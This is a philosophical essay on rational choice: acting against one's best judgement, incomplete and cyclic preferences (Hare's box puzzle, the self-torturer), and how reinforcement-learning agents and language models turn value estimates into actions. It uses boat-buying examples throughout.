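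If rationality only forbids combinations of attitudes, the buyer could also become consistent by keeping her verdict and learning to like slow, rotten boats. On Thoma's view, this wouldn't justify buying the ketch now, because the buyer's subjective reasons come from the attitudes she has now. Thoma therefore gives those attitudes an authority that the verdict lacks. Thoma can defend this by saying that the verdict is supposed to sum up the buyer's other attitudes, while her liking for speed doesn't sum up anything. This defence is less convincing if her liking for speed is itself a considered judgement that speed is worth having.

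Not everyone accepts the wide version. Hinchman reports that Niko Kolodny thinks we satisfy such requirements only by reasoning from the judgement to the intention. *Akrasia and Mere Permissibility* argues that one motive for wide scope does not extend to akrasia. When two intentions conflict but neither is objectionable by itself, we can criticise only the combination. But akratic people plausibly always have some particular attitude that they should not have. In our case, that attitude would be the verdict in favour of the ketch, which is a mistake whichever boat the buyer takes.

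Broome's account of reasoning gives Bradley some support. In his *Précis* (2015) of *Rationality Through Reasoning*, Broome says that it is correct to reason from the belief that you ought to do something to the intention to do it. He calls this *enkratic reasoning*, and by "correct" he means only that rationality permits it. So a buyer who decides on the ketch because she believes she ought to buy it makes no error at that step, and her error came earlier, as Bradley says. But this does not show that she should buy the ketch, because correct reasoning from a mistaken belief can still lead to a bad choice.

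### Arpaly's case for acting against one's best judgement

Nomy Arpaly, in *On Acting Rationally against One's Best Judgment* (2000), argues that the judgement an agent reaches by deliberating has no special role in determining what it is rational for her to do. Her best-known example is Emily, who has always thought she should get a doctorate in chemistry. Once she starts, she feels restless and unhappy. Her feelings respond to good reasons to leave, such as that the research does not suit her talents, but she does not consider these reasons when she deliberates. One day she quits, and thinks she is being weak. The essay *acting rationally* (2019), which discusses Arpaly's paper, points out that Emily quits rationally even though she did not reach that decision by deliberating.

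Emily resembles the buyer who keeps her verdict and takes the sloop. Her case also shows how someone could do this sensibly, because she is moved to leave by the facts that make leaving rational. A buyer who took the sloop because she had confused the two boats' names would end up with the right boat, but we would hardly praise her rationality. *The Enkratic Requirement* (2013) makes a similar point about people who do follow their verdicts. An agent should base her belief about what she ought to do and her intention to do it on the same considerations, because it is not enough for the two to match.

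Huckleberry Finn is often used as an example of *inverse akrasia*, which is doing the right thing against one's own judgement. Huck believes he ought to turn in Jim, who has escaped from slavery. When he gets the chance, he can't bring himself to do it, and he blames himself. Most readers think he did the right thing, and for a good reason, since he has come to see Jim as a friend.

But it is clearer that Huck acts well than that he acts rationally. Thoma's argument would apply to him only if his own attitudes, taken together, favoured protecting Jim. He cares about Jim, but he also cares about being good, and he has absorbed the belief that helping a slave escape is theft. His verdict may fairly reflect some of what he cares about. Emily is a better parallel to the boat buyer, because her verdict leaves out things that matter by her own standards.

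Arpaly claims only that akrasia can be more rational than following one's judgement, not that it is ever perfectly rational. In a passage from her *Unprincipled Virtue* quoted in *Rational Akrasia* (2009), she says that following a bad judgement can make someone significantly irrational where acting against it would make her only trivially so. Thoma instead assesses the buyer's choice and her reasoning separately, so that choosing the sloop is fully rational and only the reasoning is at fault. Some philosophers reject even the weaker claim. Brunero argues in *Rational Akrasia* (2013) that the arguments for rational akrasia from Robert Audi and others fail.

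### Can anyone reason her way to acting against her judgement?

Arpaly does not advise anyone to act against their own best judgement, and it is hard to see how such advice could work. Hinchman observes that you can't deliberate by asking yourself "why not go akratic?" If the buyer finds a good argument for taking the sloop instead of the ketch, it is also an argument for giving up her judgement that the ketch is better, so once she accepts it, taking the sloop no longer goes against her judgement.

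This matters more for Thoma than for Arpaly, because Thoma bases internalism on the idea that rational requirements should guide people. The requirement to buy the sloop can guide the buyer, since she can compare the boats' properties with her own likes and dislikes and work out that the sloop is the right choice. But once she works that out, she has changed her verdict. She can take the sloop *against* her verdict only if something other than this reasoning moves her, as Emily's unhappiness moved Emily. So the idea that requirements should guide people supports telling the buyer to think again, on which Bradley and Thoma agree, but it does little to settle their disagreement about the middle row of the table.

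Hinchman thinks cases like Emily's still show that people can reason *from* their reluctance to follow a judgement. Suppose the buyer has settled on the ketch but keeps putting off signing the papers. She might take this as a sign that she misjudged the boats, and abandon her verdict because she reasonably mistrusts it. Hinchman calls this "upstream" reasoning because it goes from the missing intention back to the judgement. It differs from dropping the judgement through forgetfulness, confusion or contrariness. He holds that akrasia itself is never rational, but that one can rationally escape it either by following the judgement or by giving it up.

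Thoma could accept nearly all of this. Hinchman asks how the buyer should resolve the conflict between her verdict and her inclination, while Thoma would also assess a choice she makes before resolving it. If the buyer has no time to reconsider and chooses the sloop because of an unexplained reluctance, she has acted incoherently by Hinchman's standard but chosen the right boat by Thoma's.

### When thinking about reasons makes judgements worse

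The buyer's reluctance might reflect something she overlooked in her verdict, or it might just be nerves about spending the money. Whether she should trust it depends partly on how often careful deliberation distorts people's judgements. The psychologists Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler tested this in *Thinking Too Much* (1991) by asking 49 students to taste and rate five strawberry jams, which experts for the magazine *Consumer Reports* had ranked 1st, 11th, 24th, 32nd and 44th out of 45. Some students wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam before rating it, and the others answered unrelated questions. The average correlation with the experts' ratings was 0.55 for students who had not analysed their reasons and 0.11 for those who had.

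In a second study, students chose courses for the following year. Those who analysed their reasons were less likely than the others to choose courses that former students had rated highly. Wilson and Schooler argue that people who list reasons concentrate on the ones that come to mind and are easy to put into words, even if those reasons had little to do with how much they originally liked the thing.

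These experiments compare people's judgements with other people's opinions, and a student who disagrees with experts about jam has not necessarily misjudged her own tastes. The jam study was also small, so the size of its effect is uncertain. Wilson and colleagues came closer to the buyer's problem in 1993 by letting students choose a poster to take home. Students who had first analysed their reasons for liking or disliking the posters were, on average, less satisfied with their choice a few weeks later than those who had not. This is some evidence that they chose worse by their own standards, although their tastes may have changed in those weeks.

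If the explanation is right, a boat buyer who lists her reasons may give too much weight to the price, which is easy to state, and too little to the look of the hull, which is hard to describe. Subjective desirability depends on what good deliberation would conclude, so bad deliberation is no objection to using it as a standard. But the buyer can find out what good deliberation would conclude only by deliberating, and writing down her reasons may be a poor way to do that.

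## What should an agent do when its overall judgements are missing or go in a circle?

Suppose the boat buyer has looked over the sloop and the ketch but never compared them as wholes, and must now choose. On the judgement reading, her preferences are *incomplete*, because she neither prefers one boat nor finds them equally good, and the Choice Principle allows her to take the rotten ketch. A judgementalist could insist that she form the missing judgement first but, as Thoma points out, decision theory would then not apply to her until she did. On Thoma's reading, she already prefers the sloop.

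### Unfinished thinking and unsettled attitudes

Now suppose the buyer is choosing between the fast cutter and the cheaper, longer-lasting yawl, and even after weeks of thought she has no idea how much a knot of speed is worth to her. She would be just as stuck if either boat were discounted by 100 dollars, so she doesn't value the two equally. If she did, taking even a dollar off the price of one would make it the better choice.

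Bales, Cohen and Handfield (2014), in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, call such options *incommensurate* and give another example. Your mother is in the path of a flood and your father is in the path of an avalanche, and you can save only one of them. You then remember that the government offers free grief counselling to relatives of flood victims but not of avalanche victims. You would rather have the counselling than not, but this doesn't make you prefer to save your father.

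A buyer who simply hadn't thought about the boats might also remain undecided after a discount, so her indecision doesn't show why she lacks an overall judgement. She can find out only by deliberating. If her attitudes support one of the boats, good deliberation will lead her to judge it better. She will remain undecided if her attitudes leave the matter indeterminate. On Thoma's reading, only then are her preferences incomplete, and only then does rationality leave her free to choose either boat.

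Bales and colleagues also argue that nobody could rank infinitely many possible outcomes, and that a theory for finite agents shouldn't demand the impossible. This is a good excuse for not having made a judgement, but it has less force against Thoma, who thinks a preference can exist before anyone works it out. On her reading, the case for incompleteness has to come from examples like the two parents.

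A gap in an agent's preferences that thinking can't fill also prevents the usual calculation of expected desirability. Suppose a buyer prefers the yawl with a discount to the yawl without one, but has no preference between the cutter and either yawl offer. No utilities can represent her preferences, because the cutter's utility would have to equal that of both yawl offers, which must have different utilities. If she knows what each option leads to, she can at least avoid choosing one when she prefers another. It is harder to say what she should do when she is uncertain about the outcomes.

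### A dollar in the right-hand box

The philosopher Caspar Hare raised this problem in *Take the sugar* (2010). In his puzzle, adapted to our boats, someone tosses a fair coin to decide which of two closed boxes gets the keys to the cutter and which gets the keys to the yawl. He then puts a dollar in the right-hand box while the buyer watches. She may take one box. She has no preference between the boats, and adding a dollar to either would not give her one.

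| | The cutter's keys are on the right | The yawl's keys are on the right |
|---|---|---|
| Take the right box | Cutter + dollar | Yawl + dollar |
| Take the left box | Yawl | Cutter |

The right box looks better when we compare the rows, because each box gives her an even chance of either boat and the right box adds a dollar in both cases. But she has no preference between the two outcomes in either column, so if she could look inside, she would see no reason to favour the right box, however the coin fell.

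Hare gave arguments on both sides but leaned towards a theory he called *prospectism*, which requires the right box. It tells her to consider every coherent way of filling the gaps in her preferences, and permits an option only if it has the highest expected utility on at least one of them. Suppose we fill the gap by giving the cutter a value of c and the yawl a value of y, with the dollar adding 1 to either:

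- Right box: 0.5(c + 1) + 0.5(y + 1) = 0.5c + 0.5y + 1
- Left box: 0.5y + 0.5c

The right box is better by 1 whatever c and y are, so no way of filling the gap permits the left box.

Bales and colleagues think she may take either box. They defend *Competitiveness*, the principle that an action is permissible if, in every state of the world, its outcome would be no worse than any alternative's. This is close to the familiar idea that we should choose an option that is at least as good in every state and better in some.

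Schoenfield (2014), in *Decision Making in the Face of Parity*, reaches the same conclusion from the purpose of expected value, which is to help us get valuable outcomes when we are uncertain. If you are certain that neither option will turn out better than the other, a theory that still requires you to choose a particular one is requiring something you do not care about. Schoenfield compares such a theory to a doctor who recommends spinach over kale although everyone knows that neither is healthier. Her argument is about value rather than preference, but she notes that it also works for preferences.

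### Does the dollar count as a reason?

One of Hare's arguments for taking the right box is that the dollar is a reason to take it, and the buyer knows of no reason to take the left one. Bales and colleagues reply that she prefers having a dollar only *other things being equal*. Other things are never equal here, because taking the right box always means getting a different boat from the one she would get by taking the left.

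They support this with a case about clothes. A charity offers you a voucher for either a suit shop or a casual clothes shop, and you have no preference between them. A coin toss decides which voucher goes in the left box and which goes in the right, and the charity adds a dollar to the right box. If the coin lands heads, it also adds a suit to both boxes. Your favourite outcome, by far, is a suit together with the casual voucher.

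| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Right box | Suit voucher + suit + dollar | Casual voucher + dollar |
| Left box | Casual voucher + suit | Suit voucher |

You should take the left box, because only that box might contain the combination you want. But each voucher is equally likely to be in either box, and so is the suit, so if we counted reasons item by item, we would choose the right box for the dollar. That would be a mistake, like adding up the separate values of oars and an engine. This case shows that Hare can't simply count items, but he doesn't need to in the original puzzle, where both boxes offer the same boats with the same chances, so no special combination is available only on the left.

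Hare also compares the puzzle with a simpler one, in which a single box contains one set of keys and the buyer may take it with or without a dollar. She should obviously take the dollar, and her chances of getting each set of keys are the same as in the original puzzle. Bales and colleagues answer that taking the dollar is obviously right here because it improves the outcome in every state, not because of her chances. They replace the coin with a die, so that the cutter's keys go in the single box on one roll in six. She should still take the dollar. But if the same die fills two boxes, with the cutter's keys going in the right-hand box on one roll in six, prospectism permits either box.

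They find this mismatch surprising, but it seems reasonable to measure it against what the boxes now contain. The left box probably holds the cutter, so it is the better box on any way of filling in the missing judgements that makes the cutter worth over 1.50 dollars more than the yawl. If a coin had decided which box held the cutter, a buyer who came to favour the cutter would still have had no reason to expect it on the left.

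Schoenfield also replies to Hare that whether the buyer has a reason to take the left box depends on how we describe her reasons. The reason "I might get the cutter or the yawl" applies to both boxes, but "I would get whichever boat is on the left" applies to only the left one.

### Looking behind the overall ranking

In *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, Francis and Gustafsson (2025) defend taking the dollar by looking at the considerations behind the lack of preference. In their example, a person has no preference between becoming a lawyer, which pays better, and becoming a poet, which is more fulfilling. For our buyer, the considerations are the cutter's speed and the yawl's lower price and longer life. If the cutter is on the right, taking the right box gains her speed and loses her the yawl's advantages. If the yawl is on the right, the gains and losses are reversed.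 The two cases are equally likely, so the considerations cancel out and leave only the dollar.

Schoenfield accuses theories that require the dollar of an "expected-value fetish". Francis and Gustafsson accuse their opponents of an "overall-ranking fetish", because those opponents give weight to whether the buyer prefers one outcome overall, in addition to the considerations that would make her prefer it. Their complaint is much the same as Thoma's about judgementalism. It doesn't require the buyer to know how much money a knot of speed is worth, only that it is worth the same however the coin falls.

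They also describe a choice between two jobs. One offers 160,000 dollars a year and 35 days of holiday. The other offers an even chance of 100,000 dollars with 55 days or 200,000 dollars with 5 days, which averages 150,000 dollars and 30 days. Someone who values money and holidays in proportion to their amounts would presumably prefer the first job, because it is better on average in both respects. Yet she might not prefer it to either package the second job could provide.

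Each side has to accept some awkward results. Suppose that a boat could end up in one of three boxes' places in three equally likely states:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red box | Cutter + dollar | Yawl | Cutter |
| Blue box | Cutter | Cutter + dollar | Yawl |
| Green box | Yawl | Cutter | Cutter + dollar |

If only preferences within each state matter, a natural principle is that the buyer should prefer a box that is better in one state and not worse in any. Red is then better than blue because of state 1, blue is better than green because of state 2, and green is better than red because of state 3. Francis and Gustafsson use a case of this form to argue that the reasoning leads to a cycle. Competitiveness avoids the cycle because it only concerns which choices are permissible, but they think its best justification also supports this stronger principle.

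According to prospectism, the three boxes are equally good, since each offers the same three outcomes with the same chances. But if we add a cent to the yawl in the blue box, prospectism requires the buyer to take blue over red, even though blue is worse in state 1 and she has no preference between them in the other two states. *Parity, prospects, and predominance* objects that prospectism can therefore require an option that is no better than the alternatives and might be worse.

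Francis and Gustafsson have a further argument that does not rely on weighing considerations separately. Imagine that a third possible outcome is a wreck, which is worse than both boats in every way the buyer cares about. The argument then runs:

1. She should not care whether heads gives her the cutter and tails the wreck, or the other way round. The same goes for the yawl and the wreck.
2. Take a gamble over three equally likely states that gives her, in order, the cutter, the yawl and the wreck. By swapping a boat with the wreck each time, we can change this to wreck, yawl, cutter, then to yawl, wreck, cutter, and finally to yawl, cutter, wreck.
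3. If no single swap matters, and being equally good is transitive, the first gamble and the last are equally good.
4. These two gambles give her the wreck in the same state, so she can ignore that state. She should therefore not care which side of a coin gives her the cutter and which gives her the yawl.
5. The left box is then as good as the right box would be without its dollar, and so the right box is better.

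Someone who thinks that the left box is permissible has to reject one of these steps. The first is very hard to deny, so they will most likely reject either transitivity or the principle that we can ignore states in which two gambles have the same outcome. This makes the case for the right box stronger, at least in myopic terms, but accepting it also has drawbacks. *Hard Choices Made Harder* presents an impossibility result that no decision theory for such agents can satisfy all of a handful of independently plausible constraints.

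The case is less contentious if the buyer simply hasn't compared the boats. Suppose her attitudes favour the cutter by a definite amount, though she hasn't worked this out. On Thoma's reading, she already prefers the cutter, and the right box has the higher expected desirability. Schoenfield's principle does not exempt her from taking it, because one of the boxes contains a better boat by her own standards. Schoenfield says that a small bonus should usually decide the choice as long as one option might be better or the two might be equal. On the judgement reading, by contrast, the puzzle arises for every buyer who has not made up her mind.

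### The self-torturer

Gaps can also cost an agent money over a series of choices. In trades like those Bales and colleagues describe, the buyer swaps the cutter for the yawl, pays ten cents for a slightly better yawl, and then swaps that for the cutter. She never accepts a boat she likes less than the one she gives up, yet she ends with the boat she started with and ten cents less.

Cyclical preferences are more dangerous, because they favour every step of such a series rather than just allowing it. The philosopher Warren Quinn's example is the *self-torturer*, who is offered more money each time he turns up a device that causes him pain. He always prefers the higher of two adjacent settings, so if he follows his preference at every step, he ends up at the last setting, rich and in agony. But he prefers the first setting, with no pain and no money, to the last.

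Andreou thinks that the self-torturer's preferences may be rationally permissible and that he should sometimes act against them. As Thoma explains Andreou's view, preferences are *relational* because they compare one option with another. People also make *categorial* appraisals, which place an option in a category such as "good" or "terrible". The self-torturer can see that some settings are good and others terrible, even though he prefers each setting to the one before it.

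These appraisals don't help him if he considers one step at a time, because the boundaries between categories are vague and no single increase takes him clearly from "good" to "merely okay". Andreou therefore applies the requirement to the whole series. Unless something unexpected happens, he should not end up in a worse category than he could have reached. To meet this requirement, he must at some point make a *counter-preferential choice*, stopping even though he prefers to go one setting higher.

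Her proposal changes the usual picture of rationality in two ways. On her proposal, choices should serve appraisals as well as preferences, and we should evaluate series of choices. Many decision theorists reject the second change because they accept *time-slice rationality*, the view that all requirements of rationality apply to an agent at a single time.

### Choosing within a cycle

Thoma argues that the second change makes the first unnecessary, at least for the self-torturer. If we look at the whole series, we can use all his preferences among the settings where he might end up, not just his preference between the next two. We then need a rule for choosing from options when the preferences among them go in a circle.

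Some rules are too permissive to help. For example, Thomas Schwartz's 1972 rule permits every option in a cycle unless the agent likes something outside the cycle at least as much as everything in it. Thoma instead uses the *Uncovered Choice Rule*, which Nicholas Miller introduced in 1980 for tournaments. It forbids choosing an option that another available option *covers*. Option A covers option B if the agent prefers A to B and to everything that she prefers B to.

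Suppose an agent prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C. Let A− be A with a small sum of money taken away. She prefers A and B to A−, but the sum is small enough that she still prefers A− to C. If she starts with A and follows her preferences, she will swap it for B, swap B for C, and then pay to swap C for A−, so she will have lost money for nothing. Applied to the four options together, the rule gives these results:

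| Option | She prefers it to | She prefers these to it | Covered by |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | C, A− | B | Nothing |
| B | A, A− | C | Nothing |
| C | B | A, A− | Nothing |
| A− | C | A, B | A |

Only B could cover A, but she prefers A to C and does not prefer B to C. Only C could cover B, but she prefers B to A and does not prefer C to A. Nothing covers C, because she prefers C to B but prefers neither A nor A− to B. She prefers A− only to C, and she prefers A to both A− and C, so A covers A−. The rule therefore forbids A− and permits A, B and C.

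The rule has to apply to the series as a whole. If the agent considered only C and A− at the last step, nothing would cover A− and she would pay. Thoma notes that in a single choice among all four options, the rule already lets the agent take A although she prefers B. Thoma therefore does not think it ad hoc to require an agent to refuse a preferred option during a series.

The self-torturer's case is similar. In a small version with settings from 0 to 4, he prefers each setting to the one just below it. He also prefers 2 and 3 to 0, because of the money, but he prefers 1 to 3, and he prefers 0, 1 and 2 to 4. Setting 1 covers setting 4, because he prefers 1 both to 4 and to 3, the only setting that 4 beats. Setting 1 also covers setting 0, so the rule excludes both the agony of 4 and the refusal to start. Settings 1, 2 and 3 remain, although his preferences among them still go in a circle.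 He may stop at any of them, and if he reaches 3 he must stop there, even though he prefers 4 to 3.

Thoma expects the settings permitted by the Uncovered Choice Rule to fall in the self-torturer's best category if his attitudes are coherent. The two proposals can differ in other cases. If A, B, C and A− are all "great", the rule still forbids A−, but the categories give no reason to avoid it. To rule it out, Andreou would need her separate principle against accepting an option that is worse in one respect and otherwise the same. To show that categories are needed, we would have to find a case where the rule permits an option in an unnecessarily low category. The only such cases Thoma can think of involve a mismatch between preference and appraisal, as when someone prefers an option she considers okay to one she considers great. We would then suspect a mistake in one or the other.

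### When the rule starts from a mistaken preference

Thoma thinks that preferences can do this, but she does not think they are the ultimate standard for choice, because they can misrepresent what the agent cares about. Suppose that, in the four-option example, the agent somehow comes to prefer A− to A, although she wants more money and the two differ only in money. A− then covers A, instead of the other way round, because she prefers A− both to A and to C, the only option to which she still prefers A. The Uncovered Choice Rule would now forbid her to keep A and permit her to end up with A−.

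This leaves open whether the self-torturer's cycle is a mistake. He might be misjudging how slight increases in pain add up, in which case he should correct his preferences. Or his attitudes to pain and money might support every preference in the cycle. In her 2019 paper, Thoma read decision theory as requiring subjective desirability to be transitive. On that reading, such attitudes would violate a requirement of rationality even if he had reasoned from them perfectly. He could still use the Uncovered Choice Rule to identify which settings to avoid.

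## Where do evaluations enter when a learned agent selects an action?

The boat buyer may have followed her overall judgement of the boats, her attitudes to their features, or a habit, and an observer can rarely inspect her thinking to find out which. Engineers can trace which numbers a learned agent used to select an action, but it is harder to say whether any of those numbers is a judgement or an attitude.

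Many learned agents are trained by *reinforcement learning*, which scores what they do. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes an agent that uses a policy to choose an action based on its current state, an environment that responds, and a reward function that scores each step. Training aims to find a policy with the highest expected total reward, and designers often discount later rewards. The *value* of a situation or an action is the expected total reward from then on if the agent follows a given policy. Paying a canal toll, for example, has a negative reward but may have a high value if the canal saves a day's sailing.

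Suppose an autopilot must choose between an offshore course and a coastal one. Its design determines whether its action depends on an estimate of each course's value.

### Choosing the highest estimate

In *Q-learning*, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, the agent stores or computes an estimated value for each action in each situation. After each step it corrects the estimate:

new estimate = old estimate + step size × (reward + discount × best next estimate − old estimate).

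Say the estimate for the coastal course is 4. The autopilot takes that course, receives a reward of 1.5, and reaches a place where its best option has an estimated value of 5. With a discount of 0.9, the coastal course now looks worth 1.5 + (0.9 × 5) = 6. A step size of 0.5 moves the estimate halfway, to 5.

If an autopilot estimates the value of the coastal course at 5 and the offshore course at 4, it takes the coastal course because that estimate is higher. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) says that such value-based methods define the policy implicitly, as the rule of taking the action with the highest estimate.

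During training, the agent usually makes occasional exceptions to this rule. If the autopilot picks a course at random 10% of the time, it goes offshore 5% of the time despite the lower estimate. The agent has to do something like this to learn, because the estimate for an action it never tries stays at its starting value.

### Learning the probabilities directly

*Policy-gradient* methods leave out the comparison of values. The policy gives each action a score and turns the scores into probabilities, often with a formula called the *softmax*. If the offshore course has a score of 2 and the coastal course a score of 1, then

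P(offshore) = e² / (e² + e¹) ≈ 7.39 / 10.11 ≈ 0.73.

Training makes actions more likely if they led to more reward than usual and less likely if they led to less. The autopilot needs only the scores to choose an action.

These scores, which textbooks call "action preferences", are not estimates of value. Adding 1,000 to both would leave the action probabilities unchanged. If one action is always slightly better, training can also keep raising its score relative to the other's, even though the difference in value stays small.

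### A critic that only shapes training

An *actor-critic* agent combines an *actor*, which is the policy, with a *critic*, which estimates value. Engineers use the critic's estimates to adjust the actor, which then usually selects actions without using those estimates.

The critic and the actor can rank the courses differently. Suppose the critic's values are 4 for the offshore course and 5 for the coastal course, while the actor's scores are still 2 and 1. The autopilot chooses using the actor's scores, so it goes offshore about 73% of the time.

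More training would reduce the mismatch. By the critic's estimates, the current policy is worth (0.73 × 4) + (0.27 × 5) = 4.27 on average, so the coastal course is 0.73 better than average and the offshore course is 0.27 worse. A policy-gradient step changes each action's score, on average, in proportion to the action's probability multiplied by its difference from the average. With a step size of 1, the scores become about 1.8 for offshore and 1.2 for coastal, and the probability of going offshore falls to 65%. If the engineers stop training before that step, the probability stays at 73%.

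A mismatch between the actor and the critic doesn't show that the actor is wrong, because the critic's estimate may be wrong instead. Many critics also estimate only the value of the current situation, so they contain no ranking of the available actions that the actor's choice could contradict.

In some recent systems, a critic's evaluations shape the policy during training, but the trained program acts without consulting a critic. *EVOL* (2026) describes a program that recommends what a student should study next. During training, its critic receives a simulated record of how the student's mastery changes, while the actor receives only the student's initial mastery and the target concepts. The finished program recommends a whole course of study without the critic or the simulator. *CarePilot* (2026) trains an agent to operate healthcare software, using a critic that checks and corrects the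 agent's proposed actions. The engineers fine-tune the actor on successful runs that include these corrections, then deploy it alone.

### Consulting the critic before acting

Engineers can also keep the critic in use. In *DexWAC* (2026), a robot hand's actor proposes 32 short sequences of movements, the critic scores them, and the robot carries out the highest-scoring one.

*Decoupling Policy Extraction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Shan and colleagues, 2026) compared the two arrangements on 30 simulated tasks, with agents that learned only from a fixed set of recorded behaviour. In the usual arrangement, the critic guided the actor's training. In the other, the actor learned only to imitate the recorded actions, and the critic chose among its proposals when the agent had to act. With a standard method of training the critic, average success was 47.89% when the critic guided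 training and 68.49% when it chose among proposals.

One study proposes that an actor trained against a critic drifts towards actions the critic overrates, and that a fixed set of recordings supplies no new experience to correct the error. The researchers drew a region around the typical actions of an imitating actor. 6.8% of that actor's own actions fell outside it, compared with 31.3% and 16.8% for two actors trained with a critic.

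*Generative Value Classifier* (2026) reports a similar difference on a set of simulated puzzle tasks. Choosing the best of several proposals reached a success rate of 40%, whereas an actor trained to maximise the critic's score peaked at about 30% and then declined. So to predict what an agent will do, we need to know both how its critic evaluates actions and how those evaluations influence which action the agent selects.

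When an agent selects the action its critic scores highest, having more proposals to choose from makes it more likely that the critic has overrated the chosen action. *Adjoint Guidance Flow* (2026) found this in a robot-control model. As the number of proposals grew, the critic predicted a larger advantage for the chosen action, while the robot's success rate collapsed.

Training an actor against a fixed critic can fail badly. In one run in *Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models* (2026), the critic's average estimate of the log-odds of success rose from about 3, which corresponds to a 95% chance, to over 80, while the true success rate fell from 78% to 0%. Refitting the critic after every change to the actor kept the critic's estimates realistic.

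### Searching ahead

A planning agent uses a model to predict the results of its actions. Murphy classes the game-playing programs AlphaZero and MuZero as *decision-time planning*, because they search when they have to move. AlphaZero is given the rules of its game, while MuZero uses a learned model. In each, a network suggests promising moves and estimates the value of positions. The search follows many possible lines of play and combines the estimates for the positions it reaches.

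A learned agent that looks ahead can act against its first estimate. Suppose an autopilot first estimates the offshore course at 4 and the coastal course at 5. It then looks one step further and finds that the offshore course leads to a choice between continuations worth 3 and 8, while both continuations of the coastal course are worth 5. With no discounting and no reward before that choice, its estimate for the offshore course rises to 8, so it goes offshore. This is more like a person changing her mind after thinking than like weakness of will.

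An agent can also use a model only during training. In *DexWAC*, a robot hand's model of its surroundings generates imagined experience for training the critic. The robot doesn't run that model when it ranks the 32 proposals.

### Weights on expected features

In all the designs so far, a value is a single number that doesn't show what the agent expects to gain. *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Barreto, Dabney and colleagues, 2016) introduces a way to split that number into parts. It assumes that each step's reward is a weighted sum of features of that step. An action's *successor features* are the expected discounted totals of those features if the agent takes the action and then follows a given policy. The action's value is the weighted sum of its successor features, like the boat buyer's weighted scores, except that the features are expected rather than known.

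Suppose the autopilot's two features are progress and calm water. Going offshore brings 1 unit of progress and no calm water now, then 4 units of progress and 2 of calm water later. If the discount halves the later amounts, the offshore course has successor features of (1 + 2, 0 + 1), or (3, 1). The coastal course has (1, 4).

| Weights (progress, calm) | Offshore (3, 1) | Coastal (1, 4) | Higher value |
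|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 3 + 1 = 4 | 1 + 4 = 5 | Coastal |
| (2, 1) | 6 + 1 = 7 | 2 + 4 = 6 | Offshore |

The ranking changes when progress has more than 1.5 times the weight of calm. The autopilot's predictions for each course are the same in both rows.

Barreto and colleagues suggest that the weights can represent an agent's taste at a given time, as when water becomes more desirable to a thirsty animal. *PsiPhi-Learning* (2021) calls the weights "preferences". In Thoma's terms they look more like attitudes to properties, because each weight applies to a feature and the courses of action are ranked later.

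Changing the weights doesn't automatically produce the best behaviour for the new weights. The figures (3, 1) describe what happens if the autopilot goes offshore and then continues as it used to. If calm becomes much more important, it might do better to go offshore and then shelter behind an island, but the old figures don't cover that option. Barreto and colleagues therefore have the agent store several policies, evaluate each under the new weights, and take the action with the highest value under any of these policies. They prove that if the value estimates are exact, the resulting behaviour is at least as good as every stored policy.

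Researchers now use the same idea in *behavioural foundation models*, which train on an environment without rewards and adapt to a task later. *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* (2026) describes a version that adapts to a new task just by fitting the weights to a handful of scored examples. The agent then takes the action with the highest weighted sum. In *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the weights instead select a policy that training has already fitted to them. The weights still determine what this agent does, but it can act without computing a weighted sum.

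### Why a language model's statements and actions can differ

A language model is also a policy. Its situation is the text so far, and its action is the next *token*, a word or part of one. Recommendations, computer commands and online orders are all sequences of tokens.

Training a language model may also involve a critic. *T1* (2026) reports on training a language model to carry out long tasks in a computer terminal. Its critic is a second network as large as the model, but it outputs a single number instead of words. According to *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026), a critic of this kind estimates the reward to expect if the current policy continues a piece of unfinished text. Engineers use these estimates to judge which outputs did better than expected. According to *Limite 1B* (2026), a critic also makes the updates to the policy less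 noisy, which helps keep training stable.

If someone asks the trained model how good its plan is, the policy produces the answer the same way it produces every other output, rather than reporting the critic's number. A language model's stated evaluation and its action are therefore two outputs of one policy, given different prompts.

When a client asks which of two boats is better, a yawl or a cutter, a purchasing assistant built on a language model might name the yawl 90% of the time. When the client tells it to buy one of them on a broker's website, it might buy the cutter 70% of the time. These are probabilities of different outputs given different prompts, and nothing in the assistant's design requires the boat it is more likely to call better to be the one it is more likely to buy.

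Different training signals may also have shaped the two outputs. *T1* trained its model with rewards for its work on terminal tasks. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a chat model on general prompts, scoring its answers with reward models trained on comparisons between responses. A developer can apply both kinds of training to the same model. The purchasing assistant might then have learned to praise durable boats because people liked such answers, and to buy cheap ones because its practice tasks rewarded staying under budget.

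There is also some reason to expect the model's evaluations and choices to agree, since the same network produces both. Training that changes one can change the other, and both may draw on the same information about boats. Testing how far they agree requires the same options and information in both prompts, and enough repetitions to estimate the probabilities. If only the purchasing prompt mentions a tight budget, buying the cutter may be a sensible response to the budget rather than a sign of inconsistency. When the model writes an evaluation just before it acts, that text becomes part of the input for the action, but it may or may not change the action.

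### Which of these quantities is a judgement?

The estimates in a Q-learning agent come closest to overall judgements. Each estimate covers everything that affects expected reward, and the agent chooses actions by how their estimates rank. If we count these estimates as preferences, an agent that always takes the action with the highest estimate automatically satisfies the Choice Principle.

Calling an agent's value estimates judgements assumes that a state can be a judgement because of what it does in the agent, whether or not the agent is aware of it. A functionalist about preference, such as Beck, could accept this more easily than someone who thinks that judgements must be conscious. Calling them judgements also assumes that the reward is the agent's own standard. This is plausible in Murphy's picture, where the agent computes its rewards by comparing its state with an internal goal.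 But if the reward comes from a test that engineers run during training, a value estimate is a forecast of the test result. The agent could make that forecast without judging the outcome good, just as a student can predict that an examiner will like an essay without thinking it is any good.

Even as forecasts, a critic's scores may be less informative than they appear. In *Unlocking the Critic* (2026), a critic for a language model could rank attempts at a problem after 200 training steps, but its scores could not yet serve as probabilities of success. Over the next 100 steps its ranking improved, while the share of correct attempts among those it scored above a set threshold fell from 0.80 to 0.54. Bradley's view that comparisons are more basic than numbers fits this critic fairly well. We could treat its ranking as a comparative judgement without assuming that its scores measure the degree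 of anything.

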